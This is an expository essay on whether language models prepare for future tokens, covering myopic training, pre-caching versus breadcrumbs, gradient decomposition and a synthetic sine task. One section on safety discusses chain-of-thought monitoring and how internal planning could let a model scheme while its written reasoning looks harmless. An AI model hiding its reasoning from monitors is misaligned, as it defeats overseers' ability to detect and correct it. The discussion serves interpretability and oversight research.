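# Does lookahead in language models grow with scale?

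## What lookahead in a language model means

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model writes one token at a time, picking each according to these probabilities and adding it to the text before calculating the probabilities for the next. Lookahead is any part of the model's computation at one point in a text that concerns tokens after the next one.

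Several research groups report more lookahead in larger models, meaning models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The groups do not all mean the same thing by "lookahead", which accounts for some of their apparent disagreement. Distinguishing these meanings requires a rough understanding of what happens inside a model.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines the training objective in the usual way, as predicting which token is most likely to follow a given sequence of tokens. Developers run the model on existing text and, at every position, compare its probabilities with the token that comes next. The penalty at each position, called the next-token loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69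 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the total loss over all positions. None of these losses measures how well the model predicts tokens further ahead. The prediction made at the fifth token, for example, is compared only with the sixth.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a transformer as a row of columns, one for each token, each containing a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each column carries a vector, a list of numbers that starts as a representation of the token. Every layer adds something to this vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position a hidden state. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

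A layer has two main parts. The feedforward network works inside one column at a time, with the same weights in every column. Attention carries information between columns: Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe an attention head as a device that reads from one token's residual stream and writes to another's. The head computes three vectors from each hidden state, a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i, converts the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

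aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, over all j ≤ i

The condition j ≤ i matters most here because it lets a column read keys and values from columns to its left but not from columns to its right. As the model runs, information can therefore pass only from earlier positions to later ones.

### How a loss at a later token rewards earlier work

Suppose for simplicity that each word in the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Paris" is one token. At "Tower" the correct next token is "is", and at "of" it is "Paris". To predict "Paris", the model has to get from the name of the tower to the name of the city. The layers above "of" could do this by fetching the identity of the tower through attention and then looking up the city. Alternatively, the layers above "Tower" could look up the city as soon as the name is complete and store it in the hidden state, so that the layers above "of" only have to retrieve it.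 Early lookup has an advantage because the number of layers above each token is fixed, and those above "of" must also work out that the next token should name a city.

Suppose that, partway through training, the hidden state at "Tower" holds a faint trace of Paris, and an attention head at "of" picks up a little of it. A stronger trace would raise the probability of "Paris" and so lower the loss at "of". In ordinary training, called vanilla training, the algorithm traces that loss back through the attention at "of" to the key and value stored at "Tower", and then to the weights that produced them. The next adjustment therefore strengthens the trace, even if that doesn't help predict "is". In myopic training, the developer cuts this path so that the loss at a position can't change what earlier positions compute, which removes the reward for early lookup.

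The Eiffel Tower example comes from *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an Alignment Forum post that concludes that training optimises accuracy over the whole sequence and not only on the next token. When the next token is easy to predict, a model can use most of its computation for harder ones to come. The post cites interpretability research in which models recalled facts about a noun at the noun itself, and treats the tower's location as no use for the next prediction. This is a little too strong, because "The Eiffel Tower" is quite often followed by "in Paris". The location therefore also has some value for predicting the next few tokens, and a hidden state that contains it could have arisen in more than one way.

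### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names the two main explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes and stores features (properties that the hidden state encodes) at a position because they help later predictions, even though they are irrelevant to the current one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the next prediction are the same ones that later positions need, so the model stores them without any training pressure to help later predictions. In the example, pre-caching would mean that the model encodes "Paris" at "Tower" because of losses at later positions like "of", whereas breadcrumbs would mean that it does so because this helps predict the token right after "Tower".

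Breadcrumbs and pre-caching are hard to tell apart by inspecting a trained model, because both predict that earlier hidden states contain information about later tokens. But a model trained myopically should perform only slightly worse if it normally relies on breadcrumbs, and much worse if it normally relies on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues based a measurement on this difference.

Pre-caching also does not have to make the next-token prediction worse. A feature can be irrelevant to the current prediction without harming it, and a commenter on the forum post pointed out that there is a tradeoff only when the model's capacity is limited.

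*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third route, called circuit sharing. Because a model applies the same weights at every position, a feature that training develops for one position also appears at positions where it is useless. A model might learn to look up the tower's city from sentences that continue "in Paris" and then perform the same lookup in every sentence about the tower. In any one of these sentences, this would look like preparation. Myopic training does not remove such features, since they help predict the next token at some positions, so a comparison between myopic and vanilla models counts them as breadcrumbs.

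Some computations do seem to need pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues give the example of the induction head, a mechanism that continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, an attention head can find the earlier "Obama" and copy it, provided that the model has already stored, at the position of "Obama", the fact that the previous token was "Barack". Rofin and colleagues argue that if such a stored feature never helped predict the next token at any position, only the training signal from later losses could create it. In ordinary English, knowing the previous word usually helps predict the next one too, so the model may learn the feature as a by-product of next-token prediction. How much a model must learn to store specifically for later predictions therefore depends on the text as well as on the model.

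### Three claims under one name

The weakest claim called lookahead is that future content can be decoded from a hidden state. Researchers test this with a probe, a small model trained to read some property from hidden states. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), for instance, reports on probes trained to predict tokens up to eight positions ahead in models' written reasoning. The correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, and longer lookahead appeared only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern.

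That last detail suggests the weakness of probing, which is that a probe can succeed because the text is predictable, whatever the model is doing. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. A probe can also pick up information that the rest of the model never uses.

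A model pre-caches when it computes a feature at one position because training rewarded that feature for its use at later positions. Such a feature need not resemble any future token. For example, a feature that records that the previous token was "Barack" describes the past, so a probe for future tokens would find nothing in it, even though the model may mainly use it hundreds of tokens later. A model could therefore pre-cache heavily even if probes of its hidden states predict future tokens poorly.

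The strongest claim is that a representation of a later word causes the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "planning" only when the representation both causes the later word (forward planning) and shapes the words that lead up to it (backward planning). They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" by the time it has processed "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. But the model would very likely have written "is" anyway, so this is not backward planning. By contrast, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers removed the concept "rabbit" from Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal state before it wrote the second line of a couplet, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

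A model can plan without pre-caching, so planning is not just a further degree of pre-caching. One of Hanna and Ameisen's prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next token is "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Representing "accountant" at this point helps the model predict the very next token, so even myopic training would reinforce it. The forum post makes the same point with chess, where predicting the next move in a game record may require working out the replies several moves deep. All of that work helps predict the immediate next move.

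### What can grow, and in what units

Probe accuracy, pre-caching and planning need not increase together as models get larger. A larger model predicts text better, so its hidden states may well contain more information about the likely continuation, and probe accuracy could rise even if training never rewarded preparation. Pre-caching could grow while probe accuracy stays flat if larger models store intermediate results rather than upcoming words. Planning could improve one word ahead but remain rare over a whole line, which is roughly what Hanna and Ameisen report for the Qwen-3 models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in rhymes and question answering across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Even when lookahead is defined causally, whether it grows with scale seems to depend on the task and the test.

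The methods also give results in units that can't be converted into one another. Myopic training yields a difference in loss, a probe yields an accuracy, and some researchers measure the share of a model's components that takes part in a prediction. Wu and colleagues found that myopic training increased loss slightly in a small model, and that the increase grew with model size in the Pythia family. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) traced predictions back through twelve other models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. He found that a single prediction depends on only 1 to 3 percent of a model, and that this share is no larger in bigger models. He adds that the rest of the model is not "holding work for later tokens".

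The two results are compatible, though they look opposed. The share of components can stay constant while the loss difference grows, because a few components can store information that later predictions depend on heavily. Oskin's result still challenges the idea that a large part of a model's computation goes into preparation. However, he left out the Pythia models, whose internal layer arrangement his method does not cover, and his direct test on later tokens used a small model of his own. At one position he kept either the few components behind the current prediction or an equal number of random ones, and the damage to each of the next 512 tokens was the same either way. Since both versions delete almost everything at that position, this shows that the components behind the current prediction are no more useful later than random ones, but not that the deleted components had no later use.

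### Why it matters whether models look ahead

Much of the interest in lookahead comes from AI safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of bad intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend such monitoring but warn that the written reasoning can look harmless if the harmful part takes place in the activations, the model's internal states. The kind of planning that Hanna and Ameisen study could be hidden in this way, and they warn that a model could scheme without alerting an outside monitor. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes internal plans as "entirely invisible to behavioral evaluation" and looks for them with probes and interventions on hidden states. Choosing a rhyme is very different from scheming, and the evidence so far concerns whether models have the machinery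 to plan and how far ahead they can do it.

The architecture puts some limit on that reach. Korbak and colleagues point out that a long enough chain of reasoning steps in a transformer has to pass through the written tokens, because a column has a limited number of layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through readable text. This quantity would probably grow slowly as developers enlarge standard transformers, but could grow a great deal in designs that reason in internal vectors instead of words. It limits how long a hidden chain of steps can be, but not how much of the computation concerns later tokens, since even a single lookup can prepare for them.

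Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, because anyone studying one would know that everything it computes at a position is directed at the next token. But as the chess case shows, a myopic model could still compute many moves ahead whenever this helped it predict the next one. The suggestion also depends on how much performance is lost through myopic training. If vanilla models gain more from pre-caching as they grow, the loss would be greatest in the largest models, which people would most like to understand.

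## Measuring lookahead by blocking the training signal from later tokens

Wu and colleagues measure how much preparation helps by training two models of the same design, a vanilla model trained in the ordinary way and a myopic one, and subtracting the vanilla model's loss from the myopic model's. Deciding what to remove from training is hard because a transformer uses the same weights to predict the next token and to compute the hidden states that later positions use, so it has no separate set of forward-looking weights to switch off.

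### The gradient as a triangular array

Training relies on a gradient, the list of slopes that give, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a little way down these slopes. To isolate the part of the gradient that rewards preparation, Wu and colleagues imagine that the transformer has a separate copy of its weights at every position. Call the copies θ₁ to θₙ, and let ℓⱼ stand for the expected next-token loss at position j. Because attention reads only from the left, ℓⱼ depends on the copies up to θⱼ and on none after it, so the total loss is

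ℓ(θ₁, …, θₙ) = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + … + ℓₙ(θ₁, …, θₙ)

A real transformer has tied weights, meaning that every copy equals the same θ. By the chain rule, its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the separate copies. Writing gᵢⱼ for the gradient of ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ,

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ gᵢⱼ, over all i ≤ j

For a text with three positions, the terms form a triangle:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
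|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used at position 1 | g₁₁ | g₁₂ | g₁₃ |
| Weights used at position 2 | 0 | g₂₂ | g₂₃ |
| Weights used at position 3 | 0 | 0 | g₃₃ |

A LessWrong summary of the paper, *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), describes each entry as how much the loss at position j changes when the weights change very slightly at position i and nowhere else. The entries below the diagonal are zero because a change at one position cannot affect predictions at earlier positions.

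The diagonal entries improve the next-token prediction at the position where the weights act. The off-diagonal entries, those with i < j, are the training signal for pre-caching because they adjust the weights at position i to reduce the loss at position j. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Paris", "Tower" is the third token and "of" is the eighth, so g₃₈ strengthens the trace of Paris at "Tower". Myopic descent, the procedure used in myopic training, is gradient descent with every off-diagonal entry set to zero.

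A text of 64 tokens, the length Wu and colleagues used for their language models, has 64 diagonal entries and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. This count exaggerates the importance of the off-diagonal part, since the diagonal part was consistently larger when they measured both in saved training checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) breaks the off-diagonal part down by distance. It divides the size of the gradient from the loss k tokens ahead by the size of the gradient from the position's own loss, for k up to 512. Such ratios show where the pressure to prepare comes from without requiring a second model to be trained. But a large gradient only means that a loss is sensitive to the weights at that moment, so measuring how much the preparation helps still requires training a model without it.

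The off-diagonal signal also reinforces breadcrumbs, not just pre-caching. Breadcrumbs are features that help both the next prediction and later ones, so they receive both diagonal and off-diagonal signal. Myopic descent removes the off-diagonal part. The model can still learn these features, but the training signal for them is weaker, which matters because real training runs are finite.

### What counts as a myopic solution

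With a separate copy of the weights at each position, myopia is easy to define. The weights μ₁, …, μₙ are myopic if each copy minimises the loss at its own position, given the copies before it:

μᵢ minimises ℓᵢ(μ₁, …, μᵢ₋₁, θᵢ) over all θᵢ, for every i

The myopia gap is the lowest total loss that any myopic solution reaches, minus the lowest total loss that any weights reach:

gap = min ℓ(μ₁, …, μₙ) over myopic solutions − min ℓ(θ₁, …, θₙ) over all weights

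It cannot be negative, since every myopic solution is itself one possible setting of the weights.

Tied weights need more care. One might try to pick the single θ that minimises the next-token loss at position i, but θ also governs the earlier positions, so this would reward them for preparing. Wu and colleagues therefore hold the past fixed while they vary the present. Tied weights μ are myopic if

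μ minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(μ, …, μ, θ) over all θ

where the last argument is the set of weights at the current position and all the others belong to the past. In other words, suppose every earlier position runs on μ. If no other weights at the current position would lower the next-token loss, added up over all positions, then μ is myopic. The gap follows as before, with the same weights at every position.

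The gap compares the best that two kinds of model can do. It depends on the architecture and on the data, and Wu and colleagues point out that it reveals little about any particular trained model. A small gap means that a model could have done nearly as well without pre-caching, but a given vanilla model may still pre-cache a lot. For individual models they define the local myopia bonus. Given a model with weights θ*, it is

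bonus(θ*) = max over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

This bonus is the amount by which the next-token loss could fall if the current position were optimized only for the next token while still reading the states stored under θ*. A well-trained vanilla model can have such a bonus because the whole gradient array sums to zero at a minimum of the ordinary loss, but the diagonal entries alone may not. When they don't, the off-diagonal entries exactly cancel their sum, and optimizing the current position for the next token alone would lower its loss.

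### Splitting the gap into a bonus now and a cost later

A myopic position can spend everything on its own prediction, which lowers the loss there, while later positions find less prepared for them. Wu and colleagues separate these effects by making the positions myopic one at a time, from left to right. At step i, all earlier positions already use myopic weights. They compare two options for position i, its myopic weights and the weights that would be best for the total loss, and in both cases let every later position adapt as well as it can. Going myopic changes the loss at position i by cᵢ, which is zero or negative, and changes the later losses by dᵢ, which is zero or positive. They call these the myopia bonus and the myopia malus, and the gap is the sum of both over all positions:

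gap = Σᵢ cᵢ + Σᵢ dᵢ

A made-up text with two positions illustrates the split. Suppose the loss starts at 1 at each position, and position 1 can store only one feature. Feature *a* cuts the loss at position 1 by 0.1 and doesn't help at position 2, while feature *b* doesn't help at position 1 but cuts the loss at position 2 by 0.5. A myopic model stores *a* and a vanilla model stores *b*. If *a* also happened to cut the loss at position 2 by 0.4, it would be a breadcrumb.

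| Case | Position 1 stores | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* helps only now | *a* | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| *a* helps only now | *b* | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| *a* also helps later | *a* | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| *a* also helps later | *b* | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

When *a* helps only now, the gap is 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4, made up of a bonus of −0.1 at position 1 and a malus of 0.5 at position 2. When *a* also helps later, the malus is only 0.1, which cancels the bonus of −0.1 and makes the gap zero. Because the totals tie, ordinary training could end at either feature. A vanilla model that had settled on *b* would still do 0.1 worse at position 1 in exchange for doing better at position 2, so its local myopia bonus would be 0.1. If it had settled on *a*, the bonus would be zero.

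So a model can have a gap of zero even if preparing for later tokens worsens its next-token predictions, and only the local bonus would reveal this. Conversely, if preparation does not worsen those predictions, the local bonus is zero, however much later positions gain. Wu and colleagues estimate both quantities. They do not compute the full split because it requires a separate optimisation for each position, and each optimisation is in practice a complete training run. Their 64-token texts would have needed dozens of runs, whereas the local bonus needs one.

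The definitions sum the loss over positions, but experimenters report the average per token. A reported gap of 0.1 is therefore a total gap of about 6.4 over a 64-token text.

### When myopic descent reaches a myopic solution

So far there are two separate things, a definition of a myopic solution and a training procedure that drops the off-diagonal entries. Wu and colleagues prove that the procedure leads to the solution, under assumptions. Write f(φ, θ) for the total next-token loss when all past positions use the weights φ and the current one uses θ. Each step of myopic descent takes the slope of f with respect to θ alone and then moves past and present together to the new value:

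θ ← θ − η ∂f(φ, θ)/∂θ, evaluated at φ = θ

where η is the step size. The theorem is that for some η these steps converge to a myopic solution, provided that f is smooth, strongly convex and forward-biased.

*Smooth* means that the gradient cannot change abruptly: between any two points it changes by at most a constant L times their distance. *Strongly convex* means that the function curves upwards everywhere at least as steeply as some fixed bowl. Formally, for some σ > 0 and all points x and y,

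f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (σ/2)‖y − x‖²

Such a function has exactly one minimum, and going downhill leads there from any starting point. Both assumptions are standard in optimisation theory.

*Forward bias* is specific to this problem. Because the weights are tied, every update changes both the weights at the current position and the past that position reads from, so the target moves with every step. Suppose the weights are a single number, and the best value for the present is k times the value in the past, plus 1. With k = 0.5 and full steps towards the target, a model that starts at 0 goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2. With k = 2, it goes to 1, then 3, then 7, and it grows without limit however small the steps are.

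Forward bias rules out the runaway case by requiring that the slope depend more on the present weights than on the past ones. Formally, the matrix ∂²f/∂θ² + ∂²f/∂φ∂θ must be positive definite whenever φ = θ, and the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue must stay below a fixed bound ρ. Each step then shrinks the distance between runs from any two starting points to at most 1 − 1/ρ of what it was, so training converges. Untied weights converge without this condition. The first position's weights depend only on that position's loss, so they settle first. The second position's weights can then settle because the earlier weights are fixed, and the same happens at each later position in turn.

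Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible because the past affects a prediction only through attention, while the present also affects it through the feedforward networks. The gradient sizes in Pythia-410M support this only loosely, because forward bias is a condition on second derivatives.

Real transformers, however, do not satisfy the theorem's assumption of strong convexity. Swapping any two hidden units in a feedforward network, along with all the weights into and out of them, leaves the function it computes unchanged. GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model in the paper's experiments, has 3,072 such units in every layer, so any good setting of its weights can be rearranged into a vast number of equally good ones, whereas a strongly convex function can have only one minimum. The theorem is still useful as a check that myopic descent has the right target, but it does not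 guarantee that a particular run reaches it.

This means an experiment can measure a different gap from the one in the definition. If position 1 in the earlier example has room for both features, and *a* is useful only at that position, a model that stores both has losses of 0.9 and 0.5, or 1.4 in total. Position 1's own loss is 0.9 whether or not it also stores *b*, so storing *a* alone and storing both are each myopic solutions. The formal gap uses the better of the two, so it is zero. Myopic descent, however, gets no signal to store *b*. It would most likely end with *a* alone, for a total loss of 1.9, and the experimenter would record a gap of 0.5. The formal gap leaves out preparation that doesn't raise the loss at the current position, while a pair of training runs usually detects it. The measured gap is therefore arguably more useful for finding out whether models prepare at all.

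A measured gap also includes any difference in how fast the two models learn. In the variant where *a* cuts the loss by 0.1 now and 0.4 later, vanilla training rewards *a* roughly five times as strongly as myopic training does. If both runs stop early, the myopic model may not have finished learning the feature. A reviewer of *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* asked whether equal training puts the myopic model at a disadvantage. One of the paper's authors answered that an equal number of steps was the fairest comparison they could devise, and that any unfairness should count against the myopic model, which strengthens the case that GPT-2 pre-caches little.

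The GPT-2 result still holds, because a bias that widens the gap cannot explain why the gap is small. But the same bias could explain a gap that grows with scale. If larger myopic models fall further behind their vanilla counterparts in a fixed number of training steps, the measured gap would grow with size even if pre-caching did not.

### Blocking the signal inside attention

Computing the triangular array and then deleting most of it would take a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues get the same effect by changing attention, the only route by which one position can influence another. The backward signal from the loss at "of" can reach the weights at "Tower" directly or through any combination of the four tokens in between, which gives 16 possible paths. Every path leaves "Tower" through an attention read, so blocking the backward signal wherever one position reads another cuts them all.

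Their version of attention lets a position use its own key and value as usual and takes substitutes k′ⱼ and v′ⱼ for every earlier position:

aᵢ = αᵢᵢ vᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ v′ⱼ, over all j < i

The weights αᵢⱼ come from comparing the query at i with its own key kᵢ and with the substitute keys k′ⱼ. Each position is the present for itself and the past for everything to its right, so it needs two sets of keys and values. To keep all positions running in parallel, the program first computes the full grid of scores from the substitutes and then corrects the diagonal. With queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and diag(·) keeping only a matrix's diagonal,

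A = softmax(QK′ᵀ + diag(QKᵀ − QK′ᵀ))

output = AV′ + diag(A)(V − V′)

Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one, and the formulas omit the mask that hides later positions. The choice of substitutes determines what kind of model results.

For myopic descent, the program detaches a copy of each earlier hidden state and multiplies it by the key and value weights. Detaching keeps a vector's numbers but discards the record of how they were computed, so the backward pass stops there. The resulting keys and values equal the ordinary ones, so a myopic and a vanilla model with the same weights make exactly the same predictions. The two models differ only in how each training step changes their weights. After training, a myopic model runs like any other transformer.

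To estimate the local myopia bonus, Wu and colleagues freeze a finished vanilla model and train a new model of the same design from random weights. At every position, in both training and evaluation, the new model does its own computation in the current column but reads the frozen model's record of the past in place of its own. Nothing it computes at one position reaches another, so training never rewards it for preparing. The frozen model's loss minus the new model's loss estimates the local bonus. This estimate will tend to be low because the bonus is defined using the best possible θ, and a training run finds only a good one.

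The paper is not quite consistent about this setup. In the main text, the frozen model supplies past hidden states, but in the appendix it supplies past keys and values. If it supplies keys and values, the new model can learn to read the stored states differently only through its queries and how it uses the values it retrieves. This restriction would also make the estimated bonus smaller.

Setting all the substitutes to zero gives a baseline that Wu and colleagues call a transformer bigram. It has all the parts of a transformer but can't use any information from earlier tokens. Its loss shows how much a model can gain in total from those tokens, which provides a scale for judging the size of the myopia gap.

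### Before or after the keys and values

Rofin and colleagues adopt myopic training from this work, but they describe the cut in a different place. In their account it is enough to stop the gradient after computing the keys and values, except those of the current token. In the appendix of Wu and colleagues, the detachment comes one step earlier, at the hidden state. With hⱼ for an earlier hidden state, W_K for the key weights, and stop(·) for detaching, the two descriptions compare like this:

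| | Cut before the projection (Wu) | Cut after the projection (Rofin) |
|---|---|---|
| Key read from an earlier position | W_K · stop(hⱼ) | stop(W_K · hⱼ) |
| Can a later loss change how the model computes hⱼ? | No | No |
| Can a later loss train the weights that turn hⱼ into a key or value? | Yes | No |

Both placements keep later losses out of earlier hidden states, but they differ in which position they assign the key and value weights to. When position i attends to an earlier position, Wu and colleagues explicitly count those weights as part of the computation at i. The corresponding gradient is then on the diagonal of the array and is kept, so a later loss can train the model to read an earlier state better. Each key or value is the hidden state multiplied by one matrix, and the later loss can train that matrix but not the earlier computation that produced the state.

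With the cut after the projection, the key and value weights learn only from each position's attention to itself. The key weights would learn how strongly a position should attend to itself relative to earlier positions, and the value weights would learn what it should copy from itself. The keys and values that later positions use would be by-products of this training. In GPT-2 small, each attention head compresses a hidden state of 768 numbers into a key and a value of 64 numbers each, so it matters which 64 combinations it keeps. The query and output weights could still adapt to these keys and values, but they could not recover information lost in the compression.

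Cutting after the projection should therefore produce a worse myopic model and a larger gap, part of which would reflect poor retrieval of breadcrumbs. The effect would probably be strongest in models trained from random weights, since a pretrained model starts with keys and values that already work. Rofin and colleagues do report a much larger gap, 0.76 for a tiny model trained on children's stories against 0.12 for GPT-2. But the data, the model and the length of training also differ, so the placement of the cut may explain much of the difference or very little.

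Cutting after the projection is also defensible. A running model computes each key and value once, at the earlier position, and keeps them in memory for later tokens. Computing what to store is arguably preparation, and Monea and colleagues classify it that way when they split the gradient into a part for prediction and a part for storing useful state. On this view, cutting before the projection leaves some preparation in place and understates the gap.

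Video generation offers some indirect evidence that the training signal from later tokens is not small. *dKV Forcing* (Li and Zhu, 2026) studies models that produce a video segment by segment, with each segment reading the stored keys and values of earlier ones. Common training methods for these models stop the gradient at the stored keys and values, so the model gets no training signal about what to store. In a model trained with that gradient restored, the gradient from later segments to the key and value weights was 1.04 to 1.06 times as large as the gradient from the current segment, and pointed in a mildly opposed direction. These models remove noise from images and store each segment in a separate pass, so the figures may not carry over to text.

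A direct test would train the same language model with the cut in each place. Until someone runs that test, gaps from papers that place the cut differently are hard to compare. This problem doesn't affect the increase with size that Wu and colleagues found in the Pythia models, because by their description every model in that comparison had the cut before the projection and could still learn how to use earlier tokens.

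## Constructed tasks that can only be solved by preparing early

With ordinary text, it is hard to say in advance which features would help only with later tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore built an artificial task in which they knew to look for a specific calculation that never helps at the current position but often helps soon afterwards.

### The sine task

The task uses numbers in place of words, in sequences of 64 positions. At position n the model receives a number xₙ from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. All the numbers and switches are independent of one another. The model has to output

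yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

When the switch is off, the model must copy the current number. When it is on, the model must instead add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers x, and the current number is irrelevant. So sin(10xₙ) is never useful at position n, but it is useful at any of the next ten positions where the switch is on.

No position's output depends on the sine of its own number. If a model still computes sin(10xₙ) at position n, neither breadcrumbs nor circuit sharing can explain it, so pre-caching is the remaining explanation.

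The probability p determines how often later positions use a stored sine. With p = 1, they use each one ten times. With p = 0.01, they use each one 0.1 times on average, and the chance that they never use a given one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

### One sine early or ten sines late

Wu and colleagues trained a scaled-down GPT-2 with two layers, two attention heads per layer and hidden states of 128 numbers, which comes to roughly 400,000 parameters. They describe two algorithms that such a network might learn:

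| | Pre-caching | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Compute sin(10xₙ) and store it | Nothing |
| Layer 2, attention | Collect the ten stored sines | Collect the ten previous numbers |
| Layer 2, feedforward network | Apply the switch | Compute ten sines, add them up and apply the switch |

Brute force requires much more of a single layer, which has to compute ten sines at once. The feedforward network has 512 hidden units, and its output, as a function of one input, is a chain of straight segments with at most one bend per unit. Nearly all the x values lie between −3 and 3, where sin(10x) goes through more than nine full waves. A network that computes one sine can use more than 50 bends per wave, but one that computes ten at once has about five. The error of such an approximation shrinks with the square of the number of segments, so each of the ten sines is roughly a hundred times less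 accurate.

Wu and colleagues support this point with a theorem whose error bound worsens exponentially with the number of inputs. But that bound is for functions in general, and a sum of ten separate sines needs only about ten times as many units as one sine.

Attention is probably the tighter bottleneck, because each head averages what it reads. If the ten earlier positions have stored their sines, their average is what the model needs, up to a factor of ten. If they hold only the raw numbers, averaging loses the information needed to compute the sines, because the sine of an average is not the average of the sines. Two heads can deliver essentially two such averages, and the network cannot recover ten separate numbers from them.

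### Results

For each of four values of p, Wu and colleagues trained one vanilla and one myopic model on 30 million sequences. They measured error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. They divided this loss by p because only the sine sums are difficult.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
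| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26 when p = 1. For smaller p, a model gets about the same normalised score if it copies xₙ correctly but outputs zero whenever the switch is on. The vanilla models' loss was at least 92% lower than this baseline, while the best myopic model's was 23% lower.

At p = 1 the myopic model learned nothing. One plausible reason is that the current output never depends on the current number, xₙ, in that version of the task, so myopic training does not reward the model for keeping xₙ in a readable form. With smaller p the model must often copy xₙ, which leaves the raw number available to later positions.

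The vanilla result at p = 0.01 is the most surprising, since the model learned to store a value it uses only one time in ten. But the task made this easier than it sounds. Training covered about 1.9 billion positions, so the model saw some 19 million sine sums. Storing the sine also displaced little other computation, because copying one number leaves most of the network idle. A language model has far more competing uses for its capacity, so it might not store something it needs so rarely.

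### Finding the stored sine

The losses alone do not show which algorithm the vanilla models learned. To find out, Wu and colleagues ran the trained models on 50,000 new sequences and fitted linear probes, which predict a quantity as a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state. In the vanilla model the probes found the following at position n:

| Hidden state | What the probes could read |
|---|---|
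| Before layer 1 | Only the current number xₙ |
| After layer 1 | sin(10xₙ), but none of the earlier sines |
| After layer 2 | sin(10xₙ) and the ten earlier sines |

The pre-caching algorithm predicts this sequence. After layer 2, the ten earlier sines all lay along a single direction in the hidden state, as expected if the model had stored their sum. The current sine lay along a different direction, apparently left over from layer 1.

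A probe can mislead if it does the calculation itself. Here a linear probe cannot get sin(bx) from the raw number x, because it can only exploit correlation, and the sine rises and falls so often that the two are almost uncorrelated. For a standard normal x, their covariance is b·e^(−b²/2), which makes the correlation about 3 × 10⁻²¹ when b = 10.

This argument covers only the raw input. A feedforward layer produces many curved functions of x, and a linear probe might combine these into a rough sine even if the model did not use one. The myopic models are a useful control because they have the same layers. According to *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens*, the probes and correlations gave strong evidence of pre-caching in the vanilla model and none in the myopic one. Wu and colleagues think the myopic model may have learned a crude version of brute force.

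The model probably reads the stored sines later, because it is hard to see how a two-layer network that computes only the current sine in layer 1 could otherwise reach a loss near zero. Wu and colleagues did not test this by deleting the stored sines and checking whether the output changed.

### Could a myopic model have solved it?

Wu and colleagues conclude that a transformer cannot do well on this task without pre-caching. This seems too strong, because there is a third algorithm, which they do not discuss. In layer 1, each position n could read the number just before it and compute sin(10xₙ₋₁), which it needs for its own output whenever its switch is on. In layer 2, it could add this sine to those stored at the nine positions before it, which gives exactly the required sum.

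This algorithm needs no more feedforward capacity than the pre-caching algorithm, and every feature it stores helps at the position that stores it, so it relies only on breadcrumbs. By the formal definition, the myopia gap on the sine task may be close to zero, even for this small network.

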